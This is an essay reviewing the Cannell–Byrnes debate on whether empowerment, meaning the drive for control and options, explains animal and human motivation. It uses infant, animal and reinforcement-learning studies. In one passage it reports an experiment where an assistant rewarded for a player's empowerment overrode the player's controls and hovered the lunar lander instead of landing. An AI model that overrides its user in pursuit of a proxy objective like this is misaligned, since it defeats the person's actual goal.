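Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three moves. A robot can let the person work a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, or let them move towards the goals. At the board, the person can flip one switch or none per move, which gives them 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of achieving a goal. When they can move towards the goals, they can achieve any of the four, but their empowerment is only 3.70 bits.

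Options can be relevant to a person's goals but fail to help if the person doesn't know which action leads to which outcome. Suppose a machine has two buttons for two goals, and each works 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the wires, a person who keeps pressing the same buttons will never succeed, but an observer who knows about the swap can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal, as much as before. The person could solve this by noticing the swap and pressing the other button. A commenter on Cannell's essay imagined a case without that remedy, in which a box encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would make an enormous difference, but they couldn't tell which action would bring about anything they wanted.

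Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random worlds without irrelevant options or swapped controls. Each world had 50 situations, with eight actions and five possible outcomes in each, and every outcome was also a goal. The rankings of situations by empowerment and by the floor from individual power had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. The same situation ranked best on both empowerment and goal revelation in 58 per cent of the worlds. So even in these favourable conditions, empowerment was only a rough guide to what a person could achieve.

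### Options nobody wants

Almost everyone would turn down a button that gave them 100 new ways to be tortured, any of which they could bring about at will. Many people would gladly accept a button that offered 100 new pleasures, although both buttons add the same number of distinguishable outcomes. Critics conclude that people want to be able to reach situations they like, not simply as many situations as possible.

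One reply is that nobody has to use the extra options. Adding bad options to a set doesn't make the best one any worse, so an ideal agent would be indifferent to having the torture button. People refuse it because they might press it by accident or someone might force them to. If torture is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary day is good, a one in a thousand chance of pressing the button by accident cancels out the value of the day. But this explanation depends on what the options are worth to a person, which empowerment doesn't measure.

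A longer horizon gives a better defence. Torture usually causes injury, and an injured agent can do less afterwards. If all 100 tortures ended in death, an agent that looked far enough ahead would count them as a single outcome, just as it counts all the ways a predator could eat it as one. The button would then add at most one bit instead of several. This defence is probably good enough for most of the harm that animals meet in nature, but it doesn't work for pain that leaves no lasting damage. An agent could recover from any of 100 agonising shocks with all its later options intact.

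To exclude those shocks, the agent would have to weight its options by how much it might want them. That requires some specific likes and dislikes to start with, such as an aversion to pain. The drive for options could still guide much of the agent's behavior, but it couldn't be the only thing that determined what the agent sought.

### Options nobody uses

An agent that seeks only options also has no reason to use what it has saved. Critics raised this hoarding objection in a debate about AI built to empower people, arguing that such an AI might aim to have its owners accumulate resources and never use them. Similarly, a person whose only drive was to keep options open would save for a journey and never leave.

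Cannell concedes part of this. He says empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and that an agent with no other drive would always choose empowerment over a short-term gain such as a $100 meal. This is why his title includes the word "almost". He also argues that much of what looks like giving up empowerment is an exchange of one kind for another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social standing, and a trip in a submarine brings knowledge and a good story. He gives an expensive meal eaten at home alone as a real case of giving up empowerment for pleasure.

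The idea of exchange is reasonable, but it could make the claim impossible to refute, because almost any purchase teaches the buyer something or gives them something to talk about. Testing the idea would require measuring how much empowerment each purchase brings and checking whether people prefer the ones that bring more.

The objection is clearest when an agent has a long time to save. Suppose an agent lives for 50 years and has a store of grain that grows by 5 per cent a year. It cares 1 per cent less about eating in each year than in the year before, and it values eating twice as much grain twice as much, so it does best to save for 49 years and eat everything in the last. An agent that valued only having grain would behave identically for the first 49 years, as the convergence argument predicts, but it would not eat in the last year either. By the first agent's standard, it would get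 nothing from its grain. If there were no final year, even the first agent could always do better by waiting another year, and if it always waited, it would never eat.

Commitments raise a related problem, because people sometimes deliberately give up options for a while to get what they want. Another commenter on Cannell's essay mentioned tourists who dive deep into the ocean in a submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Some restrictions can be explained as protecting more options than they remove. A fence at the top of the stairs stops a child from jumping down them, but it also prevents a fall that could leave the child unable to walk. Giving up an addictive drug can also preserve many other choices.

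Option value explains commitment differently. In the example with ten options, an agent that has learned the value of every option loses nothing by giving up all but the best, as long as nothing will change. Its average result is still 0.91, but its empowerment drops from 3.32 bits to zero. By the standard of option value, people are therefore sensible to explore when they are unsure and commit once they know what they want, whereas an agent that maximised empowerment would never commit. How long people should keep their options open depends on how much they still expect to learn.

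### The lander that hovered

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested whether an assistant that didn't know a person's goal could help them reach it by increasing their options. They first simulated a person trapped in the middle of a grid by four heavy blocks, which the assistant could move. When the assistant tried to increase the person's empowerment, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in an average of 4.8 steps.

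Assistants that tried to guess the goal did better or worse depending on which goals they considered. When the assistant had a list of two possible goals that included the right one, the person always succeeded and needed only 2.6 steps. The success rate fell to 55 per cent when the right goal was missing from the list, and to 50 per cent when every space on the grid was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of the goal, and the person waited beside it until time ran out. This is good small-scale evidence for the convergence argument, because more options helped whatever the goal was, though an assistant that knew the goal could help faster.

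Du and colleagues then had people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. An assistant could override the player's controls. It received the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human,

where R_original was the ordinary reward, E_human was an estimate of the player's empowerment, and c set how much the estimate counted. Calculating real empowerment would have taken too long, so the assistant simulated sequences of actions and measured how widely the final states varied. With a suitable weight, it learned to steady the craft, and players landed successfully more often. With too much weight on empowerment, it tended to override the player and hover.

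Hovering makes sense by this measure because a craft in the air can still go in many directions, while landing ends the game. But the player's goal was to land at the right place, which meant giving up those options.

Cannell replied that the game was too short for the convergence argument to apply. In his view, hovering maximises empowerment only over a short horizon. In a more realistic version, the craft would have limited fuel, a crash would kill the crew, and a safe landing would let them continue their mission for years. An agent that looked far enough ahead would then land, because landing would lead to more options. He also attributed the hovering to the choice of weight, since the assistant did help at other settings.

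His version of the game supports his claim, but it changes the game itself as well as how far ahead the player looks. In the original game, landing leaves the player with no further options, so it could never score higher than hovering, however far ahead the player looked. His reply works for goals that lead to later opportunities, as most of a young animal's goals probably do, but not for goals that an agent pursues for their own sake at the end of a plan. But the experiment isn't a clean test of empowerment, because the assistant used a rough substitute for it.

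The commenter who raised the example answered that choosing a horizon is itself difficult. If it is too short, the agent protects trivial options, and if it is too long, the agent never spends anything. Cannell suggested matching the agent's patience to that of the person it serves, but he admitted that too much weight on the short term would break the convergence.

How far ahead an agent looks can matter a great deal. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant tried to increase the choices of another agent, which could find a large reward at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant looked far enough ahead to account for the benefit of entering the tunnel, it got out of the way. With the same objective but a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel to keep the other agent out of a place with few options.

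An agent may seek options because it can't plan far enough ahead to reach its goals. If it has to look far ahead to tell useful options from useless ones, it still has to do much of the computation that seeking options was meant to avoid.

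## One general drive or many specific ones

A newborn can't look far enough ahead to tell useful options from useless ones. But over many generations, natural selection could have partly made up for this by favouring animals that happened to like things that led to useful options. Young animals might then be born with specific likes and fears that usually keep their options open, without having to work out why. Whether such animals "seek empowerment" depends on how we define the phrase.

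### Three readings

Suppose a cat avoids narrow dead ends. On the as-if reading, the cat behaves as if it were maximising its empowerment, whatever mechanism causes this. On the evolved-drives reading, it has an innate dislike of dead ends because predators killed more of the cats that lacked this dislike. On the computed reading, its brain estimates how much control it would have in each place, and a high estimate acts as a reward.

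The cat's avoidance of the dead end supports the as-if reading but doesn't show which of the other two is right. Telling them apart would take a tight place that still gives the cat control, such as a dead end with a flap that leads to three gardens and that the cat has learned to open. If the cat's brain estimates control, the cat should come to like the spot. If the cat has an innate dislike of tight corners, it should still be uneasy there, though it may put up with this to reach the gardens.

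The tests that Salge and colleagues propose have the same limit. Even if an animal behaved exactly like a simulated empowerment maximiser, that would not show whether the animal itself computes empowerment.

An animal can also gain empowerment from the way its body evolved, without any drive for it. Salge and colleagues discuss a separate hypothesis that evolution tends to increase organisms' empowerment by matching their senses to their actions. Fish that live in permanent darkness have little use for eyes, but they could benefit greatly from making sounds and sensing the echoes. A fish that evolved this ability would have more control than its ancestors, even if its only drive were for food.

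Byrnes points out that, on the computed reading, an animal will do something for the sake of control only if it has come to believe, at least implicitly, that doing it brings control. Cannell agrees that an animal's estimates depend on what it already knows. So even if high rank gives a chimpanzee more options, that doesn't explain why a young chimpanzee wants rank unless it has had some way to learn that rank brings options.

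### How to tell an innate drive from a learned one

Byrnes gives three possible explanations for why most people do something useful. They may have an innate drive to do it, as with breathing and sex. They may have learned from their own experience that it leads to good things, as with checking the weather forecast. Or they may have worked out or learned from others that it helps, which is how people who have never been to prison know to avoid it. He and Cannell agree that all three occur, but Byrnes attributes more behaviours to innate drives than Cannell does.

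He lists five kinds of evidence that can help decide between one general drive and many specific ones. One is the behavior of animals too young or too simple to have reasoned it out. Baby mice that have never seen a bird will flee the first time one swoops, so they can't have learned to. The trigger seems to be crude, roughly a dark blob that grows in the upper part of their view.

Another kind of evidence is delay. The benefits of play-fighting may arrive years later, too late for an animal to learn to play-fight from them by trial and error. A third kind of evidence is heritability, which Byrnes thinks an innate drive explains easily.

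The fourth comes from cases where a normally useful behaviour doesn't help. People get angry at characters in novels, although anger gives them no control over the characters. This suggests that people can get angry without expecting it to help. But they could also have learned that anger usually helps without learning the exceptions, so Byrnes doesn't treat such cases as decisive.

The last kind of evidence is a direct link to the body or to older parts of the brain. Some feelings come with an involuntary facial expression that people everywhere share. Injecting the signalling molecule AgRP makes an animal hungry, and it would be odd for a molecule to trigger a habit learned from experience so directly.

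All this evidence bears on whether specific drives exist, and none of it rules out a general drive alongside them. A mouse could flee from birds by instinct and learn nearly everything else by estimating how much control it has. Cannell accepts that the mouse's reaction is probably innate, and thinks the mouse is born with it as part of its value function and its repertoire of actions. Byrnes thinks much innate behaviour comes from parts of the brain that aren't learning systems. He compares these parts to a separate circuit in a robot that takes over when the battery is low and drives the robot to its charger.

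### The dispute over status

Social status is harder to classify than fleeing from birds. High status helps with almost any goal, so people could want it innately or learn to want it. Cannell thinks they learn to want it. In his account, the signal that teaches a baby to control its limbs also teaches it to influence other people. A baby can't see where its arm muscles will take its hand or what its mother believes, but it can influence both, and both affect what happens next. As children find out how much depends on what their parents think, they try to influence that too. Cannell stresses that none of this is conscious.

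Byrnes's main argument against this is heritability. If people wanted status only because it is useful, he says, it would be strange for their genes to make some want it much more than others. He is fairly sure that the strength of the desire does depend on genes, including those that determine sex, and that it depends little on intelligence or the family someone grows up in. He offers this as his understanding and doesn't cite measurements of the desire for status.

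Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model,

genetic share = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

shared-family share = 2r_fraternal − r_identical,

where each r is the correlation between twins of that kind. If concern for status had a correlation of 0.5 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, genes would account for half the variation between people and the shared family for none. Byrnes's later essay *Heritability* gives about these figures for adult traits in general in developed countries, where the other half comes from influences that siblings don't share, including chance and errors of measurement.

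The same essay shows why his argument about status is weak. Genes give people two arms, but the number of arms has low heritability because most of the little variation comes from accidents. Divorce is heritable because genes affect personality and looks, which affect marriages, but nobody is born with a drive to divorce. Similarly, genes that make someone tall or charming could make status easier to win, and that person might then learn to pursue it. The desire would then be both learned and heritable. Conversely, if everyone had an equally strong innate drive for status, its heritability would be close to zero.

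Cannell has another answer. He suggests that genes could set how much weight a brain gives to curiosity and to control at different ages, which might explain why some children are very curious about the world and care little about status, while others are the reverse. In a simple version, a brain would learn from

reward = w × information + (1 − w) × control,

and genes would affect w. A child with a low w would end up caring more about status without having any gene for status.

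This version makes a testable prediction. If only w varies, children who care most about status should also be less curious than average and care more about other kinds of control, such as money or choosing their own bedtime. With a separate drive for status, a child could want admiration strongly and have only an ordinary interest in everything else. But if Cannell also let genes adjust how easily a child learns about people, the two theories would be much harder to tell apart.

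Cannell thinks children learn the value of status partly through their parents. The small effect of the shared family doesn't rule this out, because it measures only differences between families. If every family teaches children that a great deal depends on other people's opinions, that lesson adds nothing to the variation. The fact that people care about status early and widely is also weaker evidence that the interest is innate, because every baby depends on other people from birth and could learn to care what they think.

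The most helpful evidence would be like that linking AgRP to hunger. In his exchange with Cannell, Byrnes said he knew of no part of the hypothalamus or brainstem where stimulation makes people feel they have high status. He has since proposed a mechanism. His 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argues for an innate drive to feel liked or admired, which would underlie both seeking status and following norms. A later essay, *Social drives 1*, describes the groups of neurons in the proposed circuit as hypothesised. Byrnes's theory is therefore more specific than Cannell's, but it still lacks that kind of evidence.

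This evidence is hard to get even for a simpler social need, the need for company. Tomova (2021) discusses the idea that loneliness makes people seek company much as hunger makes them seek food. If so, the brain should represent loneliness and hunger in similar ways. In *Acute Social Isolation Evokes Midbrain Craving Responses Similar to Hunger* (2020), Tomova and colleagues had 40 adults spend ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. A part of the midbrain involved in craving responded to pictures of company after the isolation and to pictures of food after the fast. This fits an innate need for company but can't show that the need is innate, because the midbrain also responds to rewards that people have learned to want, such as money.

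### The case for each side

One general drive would be the simpler theory. People learn to type, dance ballet and fly aeroplanes, and evolution can't have prepared a separate reward for each. Cannell says the brainstem has hardly any room for rewards specific to each thing people can learn. He also points out that people can learn to see with their tongues, using a device that turns images into patterns of touch. He thinks one mechanism learns to interpret whatever the senses take in, and another learns to control whatever the body can affect.

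Cannell also points to the cortex, the large outer part of the brain that does much of its learning. Rats can do a great deal without a cortex, but larger primates need it for far more, and people need it for almost everything. He concludes that most of what people do is learned, with control and information as the main signals.

A general ability to learn doesn't require a general reward. A kitten could use a flexible brain to learn many ways of getting milk and warmth, and adults learn to type because their jobs require it. Byrnes agrees with Cannell that the cortex starts with little built-in knowledge and can learn almost anything, but he thinks it learns from a long list of rewards supplied by the hypothalamus and brainstem.

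One argument for many specific drives comes from newborn reflexes. Newborns grip a finger placed in their palm, and they make stepping movements when held upright, months before they can walk. These reflexes show that genes specify parts of useful skills before a baby could discover what the skills are for. They don't prove that babies want to grasp or stand, because reflexes are actions, not rewards. Newborn bats flap wings that can't yet lift them, and it's similarly unclear whether they want to fly.

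Byrnes also imagines two identical robots learning to walk. One gets a general reward for control, and the other gets the same reward plus a specific one for standing up. Byrnes expects both to learn the same things, but the second to learn faster and more reliably. If so, natural selection should have added specific rewards to any general drive wherever a species reliably needs a skill. This seems likely, given that the agents in Crafter needed at least a billion steps of play to learn some basic crafting from a general reward. Cannell replies that babies plainly learn to stand and walk. He accepts that they may have an innate bias toward it, but regards the bias as an extra complication on top of the general drive.

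Byrnes thinks genes can specify what to reward through crude detectors, even though a few tens of thousands of genes can hardly describe a tree or a face. There is some evidence that people have an innate face detector in the superior colliculus, a small visual area of the brainstem, but it seems to respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes thinks an equally crude detector could make some landscapes pleasant to look at, which would keep an animal in places that suit it. Learning where to live by trial and error is risky because the first serious mistake may be fatal.

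Cannell doubts that people have innate preferences for landscapes, but he accepts a similar mechanism for sex. He suggests that older parts of the brain detect simple body shapes and symmetry, and that their signals help pick out the more detailed ideas that the cortex learns. He and Byrnes therefore disagree more about how many such mechanisms exist than about whether they are possible. When Byrnes guessed that describing a human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, Cannell said that sounded reasonable.

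Byrnes has better evidence from pain than from landscapes. Some people can't feel pain, because of a rare inherited condition or because leprosy has damaged their nerves. Byrnes notes that they are often careless about injury even when they know they will suffer for it later. A burned hand can do less than a healthy one, so if the desire for control were as powerful as Cannell suggests, knowing this should make them careful. Without pain, people may also fail to notice a danger in time, which could explain some of these injuries but not carelessness about a danger they know about. In these cases, at least, a general concern for later options seems to be a poor substitute for a specific drive to avoid pain.

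### Whether "empowerment" explains anything that "fitness" doesn't

If animals have many specific drives, Byrnes thinks it adds nothing to describe the whole set as an approximation to empowerment. Fear of heights fits that description, because it keeps people from falling and a bad fall would reduce their options. But a bad fall would also reduce their chances of having children, so we could just as well call the fear an approximation to reproductive fitness. It would be clearer to say that people who fear heights are less likely to fall off cliffs. Byrnes thinks that calling the desire for status an approximation to empowerment likewise explains almost nothing about what the desire is or how the brain produces it.

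He also thinks the description is misleading, because it suggests that people are trying to gain control. A quick-tempered person may have more control over others, who learn not to provoke them. But that person may never have thought about deterrence, and would probably still lose their temper where it only harmed them.

Byrnes is right about the evolved-drives reading. Where empowerment and fitness would favour different behaviour, fitness better predicts the drives animals have. Parents give up sleep, money and freedom for years to raise a child, which makes sense if evolution favoured leaving descendants but is hard to explain as a way to keep options open. Cannell's own exceptions, sex and the feelings that bind people to family and allies, are mostly what we would expect if evolution selected for fitness.

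The objection is less convincing against the as-if reading. A researcher can calculate an animal's empowerment in every cell of a maze and use it to predict where the animal will rest, whereas nobody can calculate how many descendants it would have if it rested in one cell rather than another. The prediction could be useful even if the animal's brain doesn't compute empowerment. The researcher would still need to compare it with the prediction of a simpler rule, such as that the animal rests where there are several exits.

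The computed reading makes the boldest predictions, because it applies to things no ancestor encountered. We can't predict from fitness alone whether a baby will enjoy moving a toy with a ribbon tied to the baby's foot. If babies have a drive for control, the baby should enjoy it, and should enjoy the toy less when someone else moves it just as much.

### Whether control is rewarding in itself

Rovee and Rovee (1969), in *Conjugate Reinforcement of Infant Exploratory Behavior*, studied babies about ten weeks old. They tied a cord from each baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that harder kicks made the mobile move more. Within minutes, the babies were kicking two or three times as often as before. Babies who saw the mobile move but couldn't control it didn't kick more.

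This shows that very young babies can detect and use control, but not that they value it. They might just like seeing the mobile move, and babies whose kicks had no effect had no reason to kick. Watson and Ramey (1972) provide better evidence in *Reactions to Response-Contingent Stimulation in Early Infancy*. They gave eight-week-old babies a mobile for ten minutes a day. For some of the babies, the mobile turned when they moved their heads on a pillow with a sensor in it. After a few days, mothers reported that these babies smiled and cooed at the mobile a great deal. Babies whose mobile turned by itself did so much less. Both groups could watch a moving mobile, so the difference suggests that the babies enjoyed control itself, though mothers' reports aren't an ideal measure.

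The smiles might also come from a more specific drive. People are usually the things that respond most reliably to a baby, so a liking for whatever responds would help it find someone to look after it. Watson suggested the reverse, that babies come to care about people because people respond to them. His version fits Cannell's account of status very well. But the smiles at the mobile don't show which explanation is right, because a baby would smile at it whether it liked control or company.

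Adults also like having a choice even when it doesn't change their expected reward. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), Leotti and Delgado showed people a symbol that indicated whether they would choose between two keys or have to press the one a computer picked. The average payment was the same either way. People liked the choice symbol better, and it produced more activity in a part of the brain that responds to rewards. They had no control over the money in either case and gained at most one bit of control over which key they pressed. So they may enjoy control over trivial things, as the formula for empowerment implies, or they may like choosing because it has usually got them better results.

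Experience seems a less obvious explanation for pigeons. In *Preference for Free Choice over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden (1980) let the birds work for access to either one key that could produce food or several. The birds modestly preferred several, although they got no more food. But pigeons may have an innate preference for several food sources because one might run out, and that preference would be specific to food rather than a general drive for control.

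In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people will give up to keep a decision for themselves. Participants could make a decision or hand it to someone else, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before handing it over. Their answers identified two gambles that each participant found equally attractive, one with control and one without. The researchers later offered the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to keep or hand over. Participants valued the gamble that had come without control about 17 per cent more on average, so they had been giving up that much to stay in charge. This is good evidence that they wanted something besides money, but it may have been to avoid depending on another person, which is a narrower motive than wanting more options.

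Experiments on helplessness study control by taking it away. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Dogs in one group could stop the shocks by pressing a panel. Each dog in another group got the same shocks as a dog in the first but could not stop them. The next day, Seligman and Maier put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned to jump, but six of the eight that had no control mostly failed to escape. Both groups had received the same amount of shock, so the difference came from control. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs without control had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks.

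Almost fifty years later, Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). They argue that a group of neurons in the brainstem produces passivity as an unlearned reaction to prolonged distress. An animal instead learns that it has control. Part of the prefrontal cortex detects this control and suppresses the brainstem's reaction. When experimenters silenced that part of the cortex in rats, the rats still learned to turn a wheel to stop the shocks, but later they behaved as if they had never had any control.

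The revised theory fits one part of Cannell's account well. Animals start without evidence of control and have to discover it, and their brains seem to register control separately from the actions that provide it. But the circuit in these experiments detects only whether anything the animal does can stop the shock, and its known effect is to reduce a reaction to distress. An animal could have such a circuit without finding control rewarding when nothing is wrong, or caring how many ways it has to escape.

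## How a general drive could reach consequences years away

A rat that turns a wheel to stop a shock gets relief at once, but much of what young animals do helps them only when they are adults, if it helps at all. A benefit that arrives in adulthood can't reinforce what a juvenile does, so something else has to make the juvenile do it. Play-fighting started this part of the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell, but learning to grasp, stalk or fly raises the same problem.

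### Why late rewards teach so little

With one step per second and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away, or just under 17 minutes, counts for about 0.00004 as much as an immediate one. For a reward a year away to count for half as much, the factor would have to be about 0.99999998.

Even a very patient agent would still have to discover which of its actions led to the reward. The usual learning rule corrects each prediction by comparing it with what happens next. Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013) write the error as

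δₜ = Rₜ + γPₜ − Pₜ₋₁,

where R is the reward that has just arrived, P is the agent's prediction of future reward and γ is the discount factor. Brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons closely match this error, which is one reason to think that brains learn in a similar way.

Suppose a kitten hears footsteps, then the cupboard door, and then gets milk worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the kitten corrects each prediction in full. On the first morning it predicts nothing, so the milk produces an error of 10, and the kitten learns to predict 10 when it hears the door. On the second morning the door brings no milk, but the kitten now predicts 10 when it hears it. This produces an error of 0.9 × 10, or 9, so the kitten learns to predict 9 when it hears the footsteps. The prediction moves back one event each morning, so crossing a thousand events would take a thousand mornings.

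Some learning rules work faster because they correct the predictions for many recent events at once. They still need repetition to separate the events that mattered from those that just happened to come first. An animal gets no repeated trials with a payoff that comes once in its lifetime. Its first serious fight follows thousands of other experiences, and the animal may not survive to learn from it.

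An animal with a world model could imagine the fight beforehand, but errors build up quickly over a long prediction. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 0.004 per cent chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row. A newborn's model is much less accurate and doesn't include fights.

### Cannell's planner

Cannell's solution is to give the animal something worth pursuing much sooner. In his exchange with Byrnes, he describes a brain whose parts work in sequence:

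1. A world model predicts what would follow from various courses of action.
2. A utility function scores the imagined situations, mainly by how much control and useful information they offer.
3. A planner uses the model and the scores to find good courses of action.
4. The value function learns from the planner's results, so that the animal can later choose quickly without planning everything again.

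In Cannell's view, planning of this kind drives most learning, and trial and error with food or pain drives much less of it.

He gives the example of a cat that a dog has pinned to the floor. The cat's planner gives this situation a low score, mostly because the cat can do so little in it. The value function then learns to assign a low value to being pinned and to whatever tends to lead to it. When the cat later enters a room and sees the dog on the other side, it can hide behind the couch or run to the middle of the room, where it can jump onto either the table or the couch. It runs to the middle, partly because that leaves it with more options. It doesn't have to work out how being caught would affect its chances of having kittens.

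A chain of situations shows how the value function extends the planner's reach. Suppose the last situation in the chain gives an animal 3 bits of control at every step, and every other situation gives it 1 bit. If the discount factor is 0.9, the value of a situation is

V(situation) = control there + 0.9 × V(next situation).

If the animal stays in the last situation, it gets 3 bits now, then 2.7 after discounting, then 2.43, and so on, for a discounted total of 30. One step away, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Two steps away, it is 1 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.2. An animal that never moves gets 1 bit at every step, for a discounted total of 10.

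Once the value function has learned these totals, the animal needs to look only one step ahead. From two steps away, its present situation is worth 26.2 and the next is worth 28, so it moves to the next. The totals aren't the animal's long-horizon empowerment, but they can still guide its choices.

This improves on waiting for adulthood because the animal gets a score in every situation, so it can learn within minutes that being pinned is bad. If its world model covers the whole chain of events, the animal can also rehearse it in imagination, and the values can spread back to earlier events without many real repetitions.

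Discounting still applies to the scheme, however. Ten steps from the end of the chain, the value is 17, and fifty steps away it is 10.1, hardly more than the animal would get by staying put. The value function also can't learn about the last situation until the animal has reached it or built a world model that includes it.

Long stretches without control are a further obstacle. Suppose an animal has 1 bit of control and can reach a situation with 3 bits only by passing through a stretch with none. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does better to set out if the stretch is ten steps long, but not if it is eleven. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 109 steps. An animal with this drive would therefore never accept months of reduced control to gain more as an adult, even if it could predict the result perfectly.

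Many skills don't require such a sacrifice. A baby that can hold its head steady can choose what to look at. A baby that can reach can move what it sees, and one that can crawl can get to things that were too far away. Each skill soon gives the baby more control and also prepares it to learn the next. A general drive could lead a child through such a sequence over several years without the child ever looking more than a few moments ahead.

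### The lock pick and the newborn bat

Byrnes doubts that an infant could make even the short-range estimates correctly. He imagines deciding in the morning whether to put lock picks in his pocket. They would help if he got locked out, but they would also add weight, take up room and make him look suspicious if the police searched him. Carrying them might increase his control in a city but would probably reduce it on a remote mountain. He can't tell which without some idea of where he will be in the afternoon.

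Suppose the picks add 1 bit of control if he meets a locked door, and carrying them always takes away 0.1 bits. They are then worth carrying only if the chance of meeting such a door is above 10 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent in the city and 1 per cent on the mountain, carrying the picks adds 0.1 bits on average in the city and takes away 0.09 on the mountain. An adult can estimate these chances from experience, which a newborn doesn't have.

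This is an argument against the idea that empowerment is a local measure. Empowerment may be calculated the same way everywhere, but the result depends on facts about the world beyond the animal's present surroundings.

Byrnes then applies the argument to infants. Kittens benefit from practising pouncing, baby bats from flapping and human babies from grasping, but a human baby would gain nothing from flapping, nor a bat from pouncing. Neither a newborn bat nor a newborn human can fly, so flapping is equally useless to both at first. Yet according to Byrnes, newborn bats flap constantly and newborn humans never do. He asks how a bat could have used a general calculation to work out which movement it would need as an adult.

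Cannell replies that the animal doesn't have to know any of this. An animal's estimates of its control always depend on what it knows so far, so a newborn's estimates are about its flailing limbs, its head and the sounds it can make. The kinds of control available also depend on the body: a bat has long, extending arms built to flap, while a human baby has short arms built to flail. In Cannell's view, the same drive would lead the bat to experiment by flapping and the baby to experiment by flailing.

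Byrnes responds by distinguishing what is actually empowering from what the animal has reason to think is empowering. When a real animal acts to gain or keep control, only what it has reason to think is empowering can explain its behavior. Byrnes suspects that Cannell sometimes argues from what is actually empowering instead.

Cannell's cat passes this test, because it has already been under the dog and can learn what that was like. So does a baby with its hand, because after a few accidental swipes it has some evidence that it can move the hand and can start to learn how. The newborn bat has evidence that it can move its wings, but none that doing so will one day let it fly.

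Cannell therefore explains well why a newborn bat moves its wings, but less well why it flaps them. A bat that can feel where its wings are would gain control by learning to move them into any position it can distinguish, but flight requires one particular rhythmic stroke. Anatomy may make that stroke easier than other movements, as Cannell suggests, and a simulation of a newborn bat's body could test this. He points out that simulated agents with this kind of drive learn to walk and balance, but they can discover what walking does for them by trying it, which a newborn bat can't do with flight.

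Byrnes allows that curiosity or random movement could explain an occasional flap, but he thinks bats practise far too much for that. A general drive for control could also lead to a lot of practice, because practice makes a movement more reliable and reliability increases control. An animal that chooses between two movements and gets the wrong one 10 per cent of the time has 0.53 bits of control. If practice reduces the errors to 1 per cent, that rises to 0.92 bits. But practising any other pair of movements would bring the same gain, so the gain doesn't explain why bats practise flapping in particular.

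In another answer, Cannell concedes more. A planner can consider only a sample of possible actions, drawn from those the brain already finds likely. A bat might be born with wiring that makes simple flapping one of these, and the general drive could then improve on it. That would explain the behaviour, but the part that was hard to explain would come from the genes, not the drive. The two theories would then differ mainly in whether the bat is born with a tendency to flap or a liking for it.

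The bat example is also weak evidence about humans. Cannell expects innate knowledge to matter less in brains that do more learning. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations during its training, about 10,000 times as many as a cat's 10²¹. A bat's brain is smaller still, so he can accept that bats have a lot of innate knowledge without changing much of his account of humans. Byrnes also assumed that baby bats would flap even if they grew up away from other bats, but said he hadn't checked. If they learn to flap by watching adults, the example shows neither an innate drive to flap nor a general drive for control.

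### When control now predicts control later

The lock pick and the bat show that a short-horizon estimate can substitute for a long-horizon one if the things that give an animal more control today also tend to give it more control in adulthood.

Suppose a young animal can practise one of two skills and picks the one that gives it more control now. If the present and later benefits both follow bell curves and are uncorrelated, it will pick the skill that is more useful later half the time. If the correlation is 0.5, it will pick correctly two-thirds of the time, and if the correlation is 0.9, 86 per cent of the time. An animal makes many such choices, so even a moderate correlation would help it a great deal over its childhood.

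The correlation is probably high for basic control of the body. Strength, balance and a steady hand are useful at every age, and an animal that improves them for immediate reasons will still have them later. Staying uninjured is similar, because a broken leg limits an animal today and may limit it for life. Cannell's account is most convincing for cases like these.

This explanation is least convincing for skills that give an animal no noticeable benefit until they are nearly complete. Present control correlates with later control on average, but an animal learning these skills has no present benefit to go by. A juvenile that sought only control would neglect them for anything that worked immediately. It might also avoid situations that temporarily reduce its control, including some it would learn most from. Value of information could partly make up for this by rewarding the juvenile for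 learning. But a juvenile can learn from almost anything, and its own experience gives it little indication of which knowledge it will need as an adult.

### Evolution as the long-range learner

Natural selection can favour a behaviour in young animals because it helps them as adults, even if no animal learns the connection. Suppose some kittens inherit a liking for pouncing, become better hunters as a result and leave more young. Over many generations the liking will spread, giving kittens a drive that makes pouncing immediately rewarding. Salge and colleagues describe such a drive as the proximate cause of the behaviour, meaning the mechanism inside the animal, and its effect on reproduction as the ultimate cause.

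In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated this process with agents on a small grid that had food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness increased whenever it ate. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They gave agents 3,240 different reward functions, let them learn for a lifetime of 75,000 steps and measured how much each one ate. Some reward functions did better than the best one that depended on eating alone, and all of these penalized thirst. The best penalty was small. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents stayed well watered but ate less.

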